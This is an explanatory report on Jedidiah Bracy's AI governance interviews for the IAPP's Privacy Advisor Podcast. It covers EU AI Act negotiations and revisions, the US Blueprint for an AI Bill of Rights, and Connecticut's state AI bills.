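# Jedidiah Bracy's Privacy Advisor Podcast interviews on AI governance

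## What is the podcast, and whom has Bracy interviewed about AI?

*The Privacy Advisor Podcast* is an interview programme from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership and certification body for people who work in privacy and data protection. Jedidiah Bracy, the IAPP's editorial director, hosts it. Most episodes are still about privacy law, but since December 2022 Bracy has devoted 14 mainly to AI governance, the laws, standards and internal procedures that governments and organisations use to control how people build and use AI. His guests on AI include members of three legislatures, a negotiator of the EU's AI Act, a scientist at a US standards agency and a lawyer who advises companies on AI risk.

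Besides hosting the podcast, Bracy oversees the IAPP's news output, from a daily newsletter to regional digests, and a team that produces its white papers, surveys and books, according to the association's profile *Jedidiah Bracy*. The profile also lists news stories he wrote on the leak of a draft AI Act text and on the EU countries' unanimous vote for the law, so he was already familiar with the law before his later European interviews.

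The IAPP is a not-for-profit founded in 2000. In its description of *The Privacy Advisor Podcast*, it reports more than 70,000 members in 100 countries but gives no date for the figure. Members can count episodes towards the continuing education that their professional certificates require, and Apple lists the show under "Careers". Bracy's introductions suit this audience. He promises, for example, to find out what the AI Act means for data protection professionals or how an organisation should approach new government guidance.

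According to the IAPP's *The Privacy Advisor Podcast 100th episode special edition*, the journalist Angelique Carson started the show after her boss told her to begin "something called a podcast" for the members. Carson was still hosting in August 2020, and Bracy had taken over by that October. He usually talks to one guest. The median episode is 40 minutes long, according to the directory Play Podcasts, and Bracy's AI interviews run from 22 to 54 minutes. He records many of them around IAPP conferences. He met the British peer Lord Holmes at one in London, and he interviewed the Romanian politician Dragoș Tudorache in Tudorache's Brussels office while in town for another.

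### Why a privacy association took up AI

Privacy law applied to AI before any AI-specific law did. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs what organisations may do with personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. An organisation must have a legal ground for using such data, specify a purpose and keep to it, and collect no more than that purpose requires. People can ask for a copy of their data and, in many cases, for its deletion. Developers of large AI models have difficulty following these rules because they train the models on enormous collections of data that people often supplied for some other reason, and because it is hard to remove one person's data from a trained model. A privacy officer whose company builds or buys such a model therefore has a problem under the GDPR, regardless of what the AI Act requires.

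The podcast's early episodes on AI treated it as a way to collect personal data or draw inferences from that data. The IAPP's episode list for *The Privacy Advisor Podcast* includes such conversations with the philosopher Carissa Véliz on privacy and AI ethics (December 2020), with Ben Bland on software that tries to detect emotions (May 2021), and with Joseph Turow on companies that profile customers by voice (July 2021).

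The IAPP followed in about 2023, when it hired Ashley Casovan to lead its first AI Governance Center. Casovan had run the Responsible AI Institute and before that worked on data for the Canadian government. Roughly a year later, the IAPP widened its mission to include AI governance, "digital responsibility" and cybersecurity law. The centre helps to shape training, a textbook and a conference series, and Shankar (2024), in *AI Governance Podcast*, also mentions a certificate, the AI Governance Professional. The IAPP's *Resources* page now offers a skills framework for AI governance work and a compliance matrix for the AI Act. The association billed its 2026 IAPP Global Summit as covering privacy, AI governance and cybersecurity law equally, and it has since recruited an *AI in Legal Services Advisory Board*.

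The IAPP describes itself as policy neutral, and its choice of guests is consistent with that. But it trains and certifies people in AI governance, so it has an interest in AI governance becoming a profession. That interest is most apparent in the IAPP's *What makes an AI governance professional* (2025), where Bracy interviewed his colleague Casovan about the skills the job requires while she was drafting the association's framework for them.

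### The AI Act and the trilogue

Five of Bracy's 14 AI episodes concern the AI Act, the regulation that the EU adopted in 2024. Its duties depend mainly on the use to which someone puts an AI system:

- The Act bans a few practices outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring.
- High-risk systems, for instance those for hiring or credit scoring, carry the most detailed duties. Their providers have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible, among other things.
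- Some systems carry a duty of openness. A chatbot's provider must make sure that users know they are dealing with a machine.
- Other uses, the great majority, attract few new duties or none.

Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which developers train on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks. During the negotiations, people mostly called them foundation models. The GDPR, by contrast, applies whenever an organisation processes personal data, whether or not the processing is risky. A firm that screens job applicants with AI will normally have to comply with both laws.

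The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, then each settled on a position. Negotiators for the Parliament, the Council and the Commission next worked on a common text in closed meetings called the trilogue. Two members of the Parliament, Brando Benifei and Tudorache, led its side as co-rapporteurs. The negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023, after two marathon sessions, and the Parliament and the Council still had to approve the final text. Because the meetings were closed, outsiders relied on participants and well-sourced reporters to follow the bargaining, and Bracy invited both onto the podcast.

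### The episodes

The table lists the 15 episodes since December 2021 whose descriptions in the IAPP's *The Privacy Advisor Podcast* listing present AI as the main subject. Bracy hosted all but the November 2025 episode. His colleague Alex LaCasse, an IAPP staff writer, hosted that one as the show's first guest host, according to LaCasse's *Alex LaCasse talks AI governance with Brenda Leong and Andrew Burt*.

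| Date | Guest | Role at the time | Subject | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Dec 2022 | Dragoș Tudorache | Member of the European Parliament (MEP), co-rapporteur | The proposed AI Act | 54 |
| 24 Feb 2023 | Reva Schwartz | Research scientist, US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | 41 |
| 2 Aug 2023 | Suresh Venkatasubramanian | Professor, Brown University; former White House official | Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | 40 |
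| 16 Nov 2023 | Dragoș Tudorache and Kai Zenner | Co-rapporteur; head of staff to MEP Axel Voss | AI Act trilogue | 42 |
| 11 Dec 2023 | Luca Bertuzzi | Journalist, Euractiv | The political deal on the AI Act | 35 |
| 25 Mar 2024 | Lord Holmes | Member of the UK House of Lords | His AI regulation bill | 22 |
| 1 May 2024 | Laura Caroli | Adviser and lead technical negotiator for Brando Benifei | How the AI Act came about | 50 |
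| 14 Aug 2024 | Reva Schwartz | Research scientist, NIST | ARIA, a programme for testing AI in real-world contexts | 27 |
| 13 Nov 2024 | Brenda Leong | Partner, Luminos Law | Red teaming: deliberate attempts to make a system fail | 37 |
| 31 Jan 2025 | James Maroney | Connecticut state senator | US state AI bills | 39 |
| 25 Apr 2025 | Erin Relford | Privacy engineer, Google | Privacy and AI-driven robots | 36 |
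| 5 Sep 2025 | Ashley Casovan | Head of the IAPP's AI Governance Center | AI governance as a profession | 45 |
| 7 Nov 2025 (host: LaCasse) | Brenda Leong and Andrew Burt | Director of ZwillGen's AI division; chief executive of Luminos | Company strategies and tools | 27 |
| 17 Dec 2025 | Laura Caroli | Former AI Act negotiator | Proposed changes to the AI Act | 49 |
| 10 Mar 2026 | Jevan Hutson | Acting assistant professor, University of Washington School of Law | Removing data from trained models | 40 |

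The episodes in the table make up a little under a third of the 49 that The Privacy Advisor Podcast released between mid-December 2021 and 25 June 2026, the date of the newest episode on its site. A stricter reader might exclude the Relford and Hutson interviews, which are as much about privacy as about AI.

In 11 others AI was one subject among several:

- December 2021: Luca Bertuzzi on the EU's digital agenda, with the AI Act as one of five draft laws.
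- March 2023: the employment lawyer Zoe Argento on workplace privacy.
- December 2023: Joe Jones, the IAPP's research director, on the year in data protection.
- October 2024: Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, who runs the IAPP's Washington office, on the US presidential candidates' positions on privacy and AI.
- December 2024 and January 2026: Omer Tene, a partner at the law firm Goodwin, on the year past and the year ahead.
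- February 2025: Julie Inman-Grant, Australia's eSafety Commissioner.
- March 2025: the law professor Dan Solove on his book about privacy and technology.
- March 2026: Bill Guidera of the US International Trade Administration on data transfers, with some time for his agency's work on AI.
- April 2026: Alyson Stoner, an actor and author.
- June 2026: Kris Klein, the IAPP's country leader for Canada, on a new national AI strategy, a privacy bill and a proposed social media ban for under-16s, all subjects that Bracy, in *All things Canadian digital policy*, introduced together.

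The Inman-Grant and Stoner episodes are both about children online. Inman-Grant's agency administers Australia's Online Safety Act, including the 2024 amendment that sets a minimum age of 16 for accounts on certain social media platforms. In a 37-minute episode, she and Bracy discussed age checks and how AI will affect online harms. Stoner, who worked in film and television from early childhood, gave a keynote at the IAPP's 2026 summit, where Bracy recorded a 25-minute interview. In his notes for *The Privacy Advisor Podcast*, Bracy relates Stoner's memoir of child stardom to what social media now does to ordinary children, and says the conversation covers social media, AI and neurological development. Stoner speaks from experience and mental health advocacy, so evidence about children's brains has to come from other sources.

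### Who is missing

Twelve guests appear in the 14 AI episodes that Bracy hosted. Five came from legislatures. Tudorache, Holmes and Maroney were members, and Zenner and Caroli were staff, although Caroli had left by her second interview. Schwartz was the only serving official. Venkatasubramanian and Hutson were academics, but Venkatasubramanian's interview was about work done in government. The other four were Bertuzzi, a journalist; Leong, a practising lawyer; Relford, a company employee; and Casovan, a member of the IAPP's staff. LaCasse's episode features Burt, a company head.

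Apart from Bertuzzi, a reporter, all the European guests worked on the Parliament's side. Bracy interviewed no Commission official who helped draft the AI Act, and no diplomat from France or Germany, whose governments had just objected to the Parliament's plans for foundation models when he spoke to Tudorache and Zenner in November 2023. This imbalance matters to anyone using the interviews as a history of the negotiation, which involved three institutions.

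Bracy did not interview anyone from a leading AI developer about building or controlling its most powerful models. Relford works for Google, but the interview was about privacy around robots. The table includes no guests from trade unions or civil rights groups, and no researchers on catastrophic risk.

None of the episodes centres on catastrophic risk or on humans losing control of AI systems, and the episode descriptions mention neither. The closest is a passing reference to Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit in the notes for the Holmes interview. Military AI, copyright and job losses are absent too. The IAPP does cover frontier AI in writing. *A view from DC*, a column by Zweifel-Keegan dated 4 December 2026, discusses proposals to regulate how fast companies develop AI. Timing may explain part of the gap, since Zweifel-Keegan places the surprising burst of frontier AI policy in "the past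 few months", after the podcast's June episode.

### What the record can show

For a typical episode, such as Bracy's *A look ahead at digital policy in 2026 with Omer Tene*, the IAPP publishes a short description, a link to the audio and a note about education credits, but no transcript. The directory Rephonic advertises its own transcripts and posts brief summaries of exchanges from *The Privacy Advisor Podcast*. These summaries are a weak basis for attributing an argument to anyone, but they show that the IAPP's descriptions can leave out discussions of AI. In one, Bracy asks the lawyer Charmian Aw about Vietnam's AI law in February 2026, in an episode that the IAPP described as being only about data protection. AI has probably come up more often than the lists above suggest, because they rely on those descriptions.

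The descriptions are good evidence of who came on, when, and what Bracy meant to talk about, but poor evidence of what anyone thought. According to the notes for Caroli's first interview, she addressed criticisms of the AI Act, but the notes don't include the criticisms or her answers. The notes for Maroney's interview contain a forecast that state AI bills would multiply in 2025, but it is part of Bracy's introduction, not a quotation from the senator. The notes for Relford's interview quote Relford as writing that existing privacy protections "may be insufficient for human-robot interactions", but Bracy took this from an article Relford had written for the IAPP before they spoke.

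## What did the EU guests say about making and revising the AI Act?

Bracy's European interviews run from December 2021, when the AI Act was an eight-month-old draft, to December 2025, a month after the Commission proposed to postpone the Act's main duties. Tudorache and Caroli, who negotiated the law for the Parliament, defended its design. Zenner, who worked for the German conservative Axel Voss, had more doubts. All three worried about who would enforce it.

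Bracy used his 2022 interview with Tudorache for an article, and Caroli published her views shortly before each of her appearances. The article and Caroli's writings are the best evidence of what the guests thought, but they don't show which remarks aired on the podcast.

### Which uses to regulate

Bertuzzi came on first, to explain five EU proposals. The Privacy Advisor Podcast (2021) listed the AI Act last, after two laws on data sharing and two on online platforms. Bracy warned in the introduction that privacy professionals, many of whom were still struggling with the GDPR, should expect "a slew of new requirements".

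A year later, Bracy devoted an episode to the AI Act. He interviewed Tudorache, the co-rapporteur, while the Parliament was working through more than 3,300 amendments, a few hundred more than the GDPR had attracted. *A look at European Parliament's AI Act negotiations* (Bracy, 2022) reports that Tudorache expected 80–90% of AI activities to fall outside the law. He called this "the only reasonable entry point" for regulating a technology that he thought would drive a new industrial revolution. The article gives no source for the estimate, which depends heavily on what counts as AI.

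That definition was in dispute. Zenner wanted a narrow one, because a broad one would overlap with more existing laws. Caterina Rodelli of the campaign group Access Now replied that a narrow definition would leave out harmful systems and make the law a "paper tiger". Tudorache didn't want the law to cover virtually all software, and said a good majority in the Parliament agreed. The final text covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, which leaves out software that only follows rules written by people.

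Members also disagreed about how to measure risk. According to Tudorache, the left wanted organisations to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights, while the right wanted risk assessments to list the system's benefits too. He thought both sides still accepted the principle of ranking uses by risk.

Zenner also accepted it, but he objected to how the Commission had combined fundamental rights with product safety in one law. His example was an AI system that guides eye surgery more precisely than any doctor. The Act would classify it as high-risk and require human oversight, and a doctor who intervened might injure the patient. The final text reduces this problem by requiring oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Alberto Di Felice of the industry association DIGITALEUROPE made a similar complaint about lifts, which can be dangerous but hardly threaten fundamental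 rights. Negotiators returned to the issue in 2026.

Tudorache told Bracy that nobody was trying to "chip away at or add to" the GDPR. One possible exception was regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new systems under a regulator's supervision. Negotiators had not yet decided whether companies could use personal data there in ways the GDPR would otherwise restrict. The final Act allows some reuse of personal data in sandboxes, under strict conditions, for certain systems that serve the public interest.

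Tudorache had also watched data protection authorities struggle to enforce the GDPR with too few staff. He wanted a strong EU board with its own secretariat to oversee the AI Act, and he largely got it. The Act created a board of national representatives, and the AI Office, a new unit of the Commission, serves as the board's secretariat.

### France, Germany and foundation models

The Commission's 2021 draft based duties on how AI was used, but a foundation model has no single use. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) traced how the other institutions tried to address this. Under the French presidency, the Council proposed some duties for general-purpose AI that might be used in a high-risk system. Under the Czech presidency that followed, it proposed that such AI should meet every high-risk requirement. In June 2023 the Parliament introduced the term "foundation model" and gave developers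 of these models duties regardless of risk category. This went beyond the principle Tudorache had defended to Bracy, because it regulated a technology however people used it.

By the autumn, negotiators were making progress on a graduated scheme with stricter rules for more powerful models, according to *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023). The law firm Sidley reported in *EU Moving Closer to an AI Act?* (2023) that several governments, including France's and Germany's, then objected at a technical meeting on 10 November. The Parliament's team reportedly ended the meeting early.

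Bracy spoke to Tudorache and Zenner within a week, at an IAPP congress in Brussels. The IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* quotes one-on-one interviews with both men at that congress, quite possibly the ones on the podcast. It reports that France and Germany argued the rules would hurt young European developers such as the French company Mistral. Later that month the two governments joined Italy in proposing codes of conduct, at first without penalties, arguing that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying technology. Supporters of binding rules answered that a firm building a hiring tool on someone else's model can't inspect the training data or repair the model, so unless the model's developer has duties too, the smaller firm is responsible for faults it can't fix.

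Zenner said that as he left the failed meeting, he would have put the chance of a law at "maybe 0% or 10%". Five days later he was back to 50-50, the same odds he had given a year earlier for the Act turning out well. Tudorache was more hopeful. He said the negotiators would have to solve three connected disputes together: foundation models, which he considered the hardest; police use of live biometric identification, such as facial recognition, in public places; and how to divide enforcement between national and EU authorities. He treated the meeting on 6 December as the last chance.

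That session lasted 22 hours, according to the IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* (2023), and it took another to reach the deal of 8 December. The compromise on models has two levels:

- Developers of general-purpose models have to document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of this.
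- Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft or attack. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10^25 computing operations.

The Parliament won binding duties for AI models, backed by fines. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. France and Germany also won concessions, since the heaviest duties fall on a few developers and companies can use a code of practice to show compliance. The Parliament conceded more on biometric identification, which police may use live in public for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

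Bertuzzi returned three days after the deal to discuss the negotiations and what would come next. The German Marshall Fund's *A Deal on the EU's AI Act* described the agreement as provisional and said more bargaining would follow behind the scenes. Caroli later wrote that she and her colleagues were still arguing with the Commission in January 2024 over the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's articles.

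### Caroli's defence of the Act

Caroli's first interview, in May 2024, covered how the Act differs from the GDPR, the rights it gives individuals, its critics and whether it could keep up with technology. She had addressed all of these two weeks earlier in an essay, the IAPP's *Will the EU AI Act work?*

Caroli thought the AI Act differed from the GDPR mainly in enforcement. Under the GDPR, a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the authority of the country where it is established. For most large non-European technology companies that is Ireland, where a notorious backlog developed. The AI Act borrows its system from product safety law, so authorities can act against an unlawful product on sale in their country, wherever the provider is based. Caroli expected this to spread the work more evenly. She worried most that product inspectors wouldn't have the skills to judge AI,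 and she wanted each country to combine them with data protection experts. Zenner has raised similar concerns elsewhere. The notes to his interview on the browser company Brave's podcast mention a shortage of AI experts and the difficulty of enforcing the law across 27 countries.

Caroli divided the Act's critics into two camps. One, concerned with data protection and fundamental rights, thought it wrong to treat a system that helps decide asylum claims like a piece of machinery. Caroli agreed that AI "is not a toaster", and pointed to two changes since the Commission's draft. People can now demand a meaningful explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk AI, and some organisations must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using such systems. The assessment requirement mainly covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring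 or for pricing life and health insurance, so an ordinary private employer with a hiring tool doesn't have to do the assessment.

Other critics argued that AI changes too fast for a type of law designed for products such as toys and lifts. Caroli answered that the Commission can update the threshold for models with systemic risk and most of the annexes without a new law. Technical standards, written largely by industry, would supply the details. She conceded that the Commission can't change definitions or add bans this way, because EU law reserves such essential matters for legislators. She suggested a quick, targeted amendment for those changes.

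In the IAPP essay, Caroli criticised the Act for ranking a system by its intended purpose, since hardly any modern system has only one. A provider can easily claim that its product is meant for something the Act doesn't list, and responsibility then shifts to the customer who uses it differently. Caroli thought this flaw could make most of the regulation impossible to implement. She also wondered whether the EU should have regulated an organisation's internal practices as a whole, instead of each high-risk system separately.

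### The GDPR reopened

Anu Talus chairs the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities and issues guidance on the GDPR. In *EU enforcement and guidance*, Bracy introduced their conversation as being about the board's priorities. They spoke in Brussels just before the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. One part of the package concerned the GDPR and another the AI Act.

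Her public statements at the time were about the GDPR part. Before the package was released, she warned that it might go too far on sensitive data, the GDPR's category for information such as a person's religion, health or politics. Newman (2025) reported in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* that, on the day the podcast appeared, she was "quite relieved" that the Commission had dropped one change to this category. She still opposed a plan to narrow the definition of personal data. In a statement after the EDPB's *115th Plenary meeting*, she supported simplification, "but not at the expense of fundamental rights".

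Companies also wanted to know how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. *Joint guidelines on GDPR-AI Act interplay to come soon, EDPS says* (Andrews, 2025) reported a promise that the board and the Commission would issue guidance by early 2026. In June 2026 a first draft was still to come, according to the IAPP's *A sneak peek into upcoming guidelines on GDPR-AI Act interplay* (2026).

The AI part of the package would also move the boundary between the AI Act and the GDPR, although Tudorache had given an assurance that the Act would leave the GDPR alone. To check whether a hiring tool rejects more applicants from one ethnic group, its developer needs to know the applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR treats as sensitive. The 2024 Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect bias, subject to safeguards. The Commission now proposed to extend this permission to every provider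 and make it a separate legal basis for using the data. Caroli (2025), in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, recalled that the Commission had tried to insert the words "additional legal basis" until the very end of the original negotiations, and that the Parliament's team had kept them out. She feared that the change would allow massive collection of sensitive data.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

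Caroli returned to the podcast on 17 December 2025 to discuss the amendment and how she expected the negotiations to go. The most urgent item was the timetable for high-risk systems, which the Act divides into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, and Annex I lists product safety laws, such as those on medical devices and toys.

| | Original Act | Commission's proposal | Law as adopted |
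|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission decides that standards and other support are ready; 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after that decision; 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

For software that ranks job applicants, the deadline moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Under the Commission's version, the developer could not have known its deadline in advance. If the Commission had declared the standards ready on 27 July 2026, the day the amendment took effect, the duties would have applied from late January 2027, a delay of just under six months. If the Commission had never declared them ready, the delay would have been the full 16 months.

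The case for postponement was that companies would otherwise have to meet broad requirements without standards explaining how. In 2022, Di Felice had predicted to the IAPP that in two years "there's going to be zero harmonized standards." In its proposal, the Commission cited the missing standards and governments' slowness in appointing authorities to enforce the Act.

Caroli found the argument about standards weak. She wrote that standards are voluntary and that a company can show compliance in other ways. That is correct, but a small firm without a lawyer or an auditor would probably find those other ways expensive. Her stronger point was that the Act can't work without national enforcement authorities, which many countries hadn't finished setting up. This also counts against her own 2024 essay, which presented enforcement through national authorities as one of the Act's advantages over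 the GDPR.

She had two further objections to the Commission's scheme. Companies help write the standards, so they would have a reason to work slowly if the deadline depended on the standards. And if AI moves too fast for regulators, as the Commission itself kept saying, the rules might no longer be relevant after a two-year wait.

The Council and the Parliament soon favoured fixed dates. Roccia (2026), in *Time is of the — high-risk — essence*, found them in the Council's draft of 23 January and the Parliament's of 5 February. She complained that neither companies nor regulators had legal certainty about the deadline while the amendment was pending. Fixed dates let companies plan and, at least in principle, remove the incentive Caroli had identified. But the duties will apply in December 2027 even if the standards aren't ready, in which case companies will have the same argument for another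 postponement.

### Caroli's forecasts and the result

Caroli published her forecasts on the day of the proposal, four weeks before the second interview. She expected the negotiations to be "messy, full of amendments and furious lobbying", and they were. Bracy (2026) reported in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* that a 12-hour session collapsed on the night of 28 April 2026. Companies then had three months left and did not know which deadline applied. Negotiators reached an agreement at 4:30 a.m. on 7 May.

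Caroli also warned that the amendment might miss 2 August 2026, in which case the original rules would apply for a few months and then stop. She argued that the Commission could have avoided this risk by putting the delay in a short separate law, which might have taken only a couple of months. She compared the amendment to an earlier package on sustainability rules, for which the Parliament had needed almost nine months just to settle its own position. The AI amendment went much faster. It entered into force on 27 July, just over eight months after the proposal and six days before the deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). This doesn't prove Caroli wrong, because she hadn't put a probability on the risk and the amendment met the deadline only narrowly.

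Caroli's most accurate forecast was about registration. A provider can claim that a system intended for a sensitive use, such as hiring, isn't high-risk because it performs only basic tasks. The original Act required providers making this claim to register the system in an EU database, and the Commission wanted to drop that requirement. Caroli predicted "massive backlash", because without the register a provider could avoid the rules and leave no trace. The final deal restored the requirement, as Bracy noted in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. She was also right that the provision on sensitive data would be controversial, but the Commission got much of what it wanted on that provision. Providers of all AI systems may now use such data to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

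Caroli missed the issue that broke up the April talks. The Parliament wanted to move AI in products such as medical devices and toys from the AI Act to the safety laws for each product. In her November post, Caroli gave the overlap with product laws one line, calling further clarification helpful. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had supported looser rules for industrial AI, and companies such as Siemens complained of double regulation. Benifei, Caroli's former employer, objected that the plan would split one law into "twelve separate compliance logics", and the Council also resisted it. The compromise exempts machinery, for which the Commission can add AI requirements under the machinery law, and keeps medical devices under the Act. This partly addresses Zenner's 2022 complaint about mixing product safety with fundamental rights.

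Zenner told Bracy that such "minor steps" would not solve the structural problems of the EU's digital rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology lobby, called the delay the "bare minimum", while the consumer organisation BEUC thought the deal rolled back important protections. Caroli had predicted in November that, apart from the provision on data, the changes would do little to reduce companies' work. The Verfassungsblog essay *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), which holds that the Act overregulates, similarly concluded that Brussels had only given itself more time.

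## What did American and British guests say about how governments should regulate AI?

The United States had no general AI law to revise. Congress had passed only narrow laws, such as one against sexual deepfakes in May 2025, and had left the rest to presidents, agencies and the states. Bracy's American guests therefore discussed measures that were weaker or more local than the AI Act: a set of White House principles, a state senator's bills and regulations under a state privacy law. His British guest, Lord Holmes, was promoting an AI law that the British government didn't want.

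### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, helped to write the Blueprint while working in the White House science office, which published it in October 2022. He came on the podcast in August 2023 to discuss how the document fitted among other AI guidelines and what professionals should know about it, according to the IAPP's episode notes. The Blueprint covers automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services, and it has five principles:

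- Systems should be safe and effective, so developers should test them before release and monitor them afterwards.
- Systems should not discriminate, and designers should check them for unequal effects.
- People should have a say over their data, and systems should collect only what they need.
- People should know when an automated system is in use and why it reached a result that affects them.
- People should be able to choose a human instead, where appropriate, and to reach one when the system fails.

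The Blueprint is not binding. It states that it is not government policy, and a person refused a loan by an algorithm cannot sue under it. President Biden made some of its principles binding within the government. His October 2023 executive order built on the Blueprint, and March 2024 rules from his budget office required federal agencies to assess AI that affects people's rights.

Those rules depended on who was president. In October 2024 Bracy's colleague Cobun Zweifel-Keegan joined him to compare Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on privacy and AI. The episode notes liken this to "reading tea leaves", but the Republican platform explicitly promised to repeal Biden's order. Trump repealed it on his first day in office. His budget office replaced the agency rules in April 2025 but still required testing and impact assessments for "high-impact" AI.

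### Maroney's bill

James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, wanted to put similar protections into law and apply them to private companies. He had helped write the state's 2022 privacy act and a 2023 law on the state government's own use of AI. In 2024 the state Senate passed his bill on private companies, but it died after Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, threatened a veto. Maroney was preparing a second attempt, Senate Bill 2, when he spoke to Bracy in January 2025.

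The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 2* (2025) describes the version of the bill that reached the Senate that spring. It applied to AI systems intended to make, or be a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a resident, such as one on a job, loan, home or insurance. It required both developers and deployers, the organisations using the systems, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment or impact.

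If a supermarket chain had bought software to rank job applicants, the developer would have had to document the software's purpose, its known limitations, the kinds of data used in training and the tests for discrimination. The chain would have needed a risk management programme, an impact assessment before using the software and another every year. It would also have had to tell applicants about the software in advance. A rejected applicant could have learned the main reasons for the decision, corrected wrong data and appealed if the error had affected the decision, with a human reviewing the appeal where feasible. If the software was found to have discriminated against 1,000 people or more, the attorney general would have had to be told within 90 days.

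Only the attorney general could enforce these duties, and companies had a one-year grace period to correct violations. A large exception also applied when a person had meaningfully considered the data and had the authority to change the result, because the AI system's output then did not count as a substantial factor. The chain might have avoided most of the duties by having a manager review the rankings, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether the review was meaningful.

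### Why act without Congress?

Maroney's first argument for state laws is that states can get things done faster than the federal government. The IAPP's *What's next for US state-level AI legislation* (2023) reports that he said this at an IAPP conference. The history of privacy law supports him. In January 2023, the lawyer Omer Tene explained on Bracy's podcast why he thought a federal privacy law still had a chance in the new Congress, but that Congress ended without passing one.

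The usual objection to state AI laws is that fifty states will write fifty different ones. CT Mirror (2025), a local news site, reported that Lamont complained of "a patchwork quilt of regulations", with Connecticut's probably stricter than most. Maroney's answer was to coordinate with lawmakers in other states. While working on the privacy act, he had begun comparing notes with Robert Rodriguez, a Colorado senator writing a similar law. Their conversations grew into a working group supported by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. In late 2023 it met every two weeks and drew about 100 lawmakers and staff from almost 30 states. In *US state AI legislation in 2025*, Bracy said that by then the group had more than 200 members from both parties. Maroney hoped shared definitions would make it easier for companies to comply.

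He applied this to his own bill. MultiState's *The Return of Connecticut's SB 2* describes how he moved the 2025 version closer to Colorado's 2024 AI law, for example by exempting spreadsheets and spellcheckers. The bill also let a company reuse a reasonably similar assessment made for another law. But coordination works only while the states keep to the same model, and Colorado was already reconsidering its law. Privacy Daily's *Conn. Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI, Privacy Bills* reported in April 2025 that the multistate group had paused.

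Lamont's office also thought the bill would drive investment away from Connecticut. His chief innovation officer, Dan O'Keefe, said companies would take it to mean "You can't take risks here", and that a state with 1% of the US population shouldn't be among the first to regulate AI. This objection is weaker than the patchwork one, because the bill covered anyone doing business in Connecticut. A company that moved its offices to another state would still be covered unless it gave up its Connecticut customers.

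Maroney thought regulation could help Connecticut's economy. He made the case most fully on another podcast, *Scaling Laws* (Chilson, Frazier and colleagues, 2025). He said the state would not produce the next OpenAI, so its gains would come from insurers, hospitals and defence manufacturers using AI well. He added that people are more willing to use a system if they know someone has tested it. Neither he nor Lamont's office offered figures. In March 2025, Bracy and the law professor Dan Solove discussed whether the supposed trade-off between regulation and innovation is a fallacy.

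### What became of the bill

Ten days after the podcast appeared, Maroney told Connecticut Public (2025) that one of Lamont's concerns had been going first, and that Colorado had now done so. But another veto was still likely, so in mid-May Maroney agreed to a late-night rewrite, and the Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 4. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's analysis, the amended bill dropped the duty of care, the impact assessments and most of the developers' duties. Companies would still have had to notify people, explain adverse decisions and hear appeals. The analysis no longer lists the exception for human review, so the remaining duties may have applied to more systems.

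Senator Gary Winfield voted for the rewritten bill but said it had "a glaring hole" where the protection against discrimination had been. Maroney told Pluribus News he was disappointed that he hadn't built a bigger coalition to save the important parts. Lamont threatened to veto even the compromise, and the speaker of the House never called a vote, CT Mirror reported in July.

Bracy had predicted that state AI bills would proliferate in 2025, and Perkins Coie's *AI Governance* (2026) counts more than 1,000. But Virginia's governor vetoed a bill with goals like Maroney's, and another in New Mexico did not pass. Most of the laws that passed were narrower, covering, for example, chatbots or the developers of the most powerful models.

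On *Scaling Laws* in December 2025, Maroney predicted that states would focus in 2026 on chatbots, disclosure and particular industries, and said his next bill would cover automated decisions only in employment. Connecticut's 2026 session went much as he expected. The Senate passed Senate Bill 5 by 32–4 on 21 April, and the House passed it by 131–17 on 1 May, according to IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors* (2026). Lamont announced on 2 June that he had signed it.

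The table compares the rules on automated decisions in the three versions.

| | SB 2 before the rewrite (April 2025) | SB 2 as the Senate passed it (May 2025) | Public Act 26-15 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Jobs, education, credit, housing, insurance, legal services, essential health and government services | Jobs, education, loans, housing, legal and public services | Jobs |
| Duty of care against discrimination | Yes | No | No |
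| Impact assessments | Before use and yearly | No | No |
| Telling people about the system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Rewritten in the Senate | No House vote | Law; job rules cover systems deployed from 1 October 2027 |

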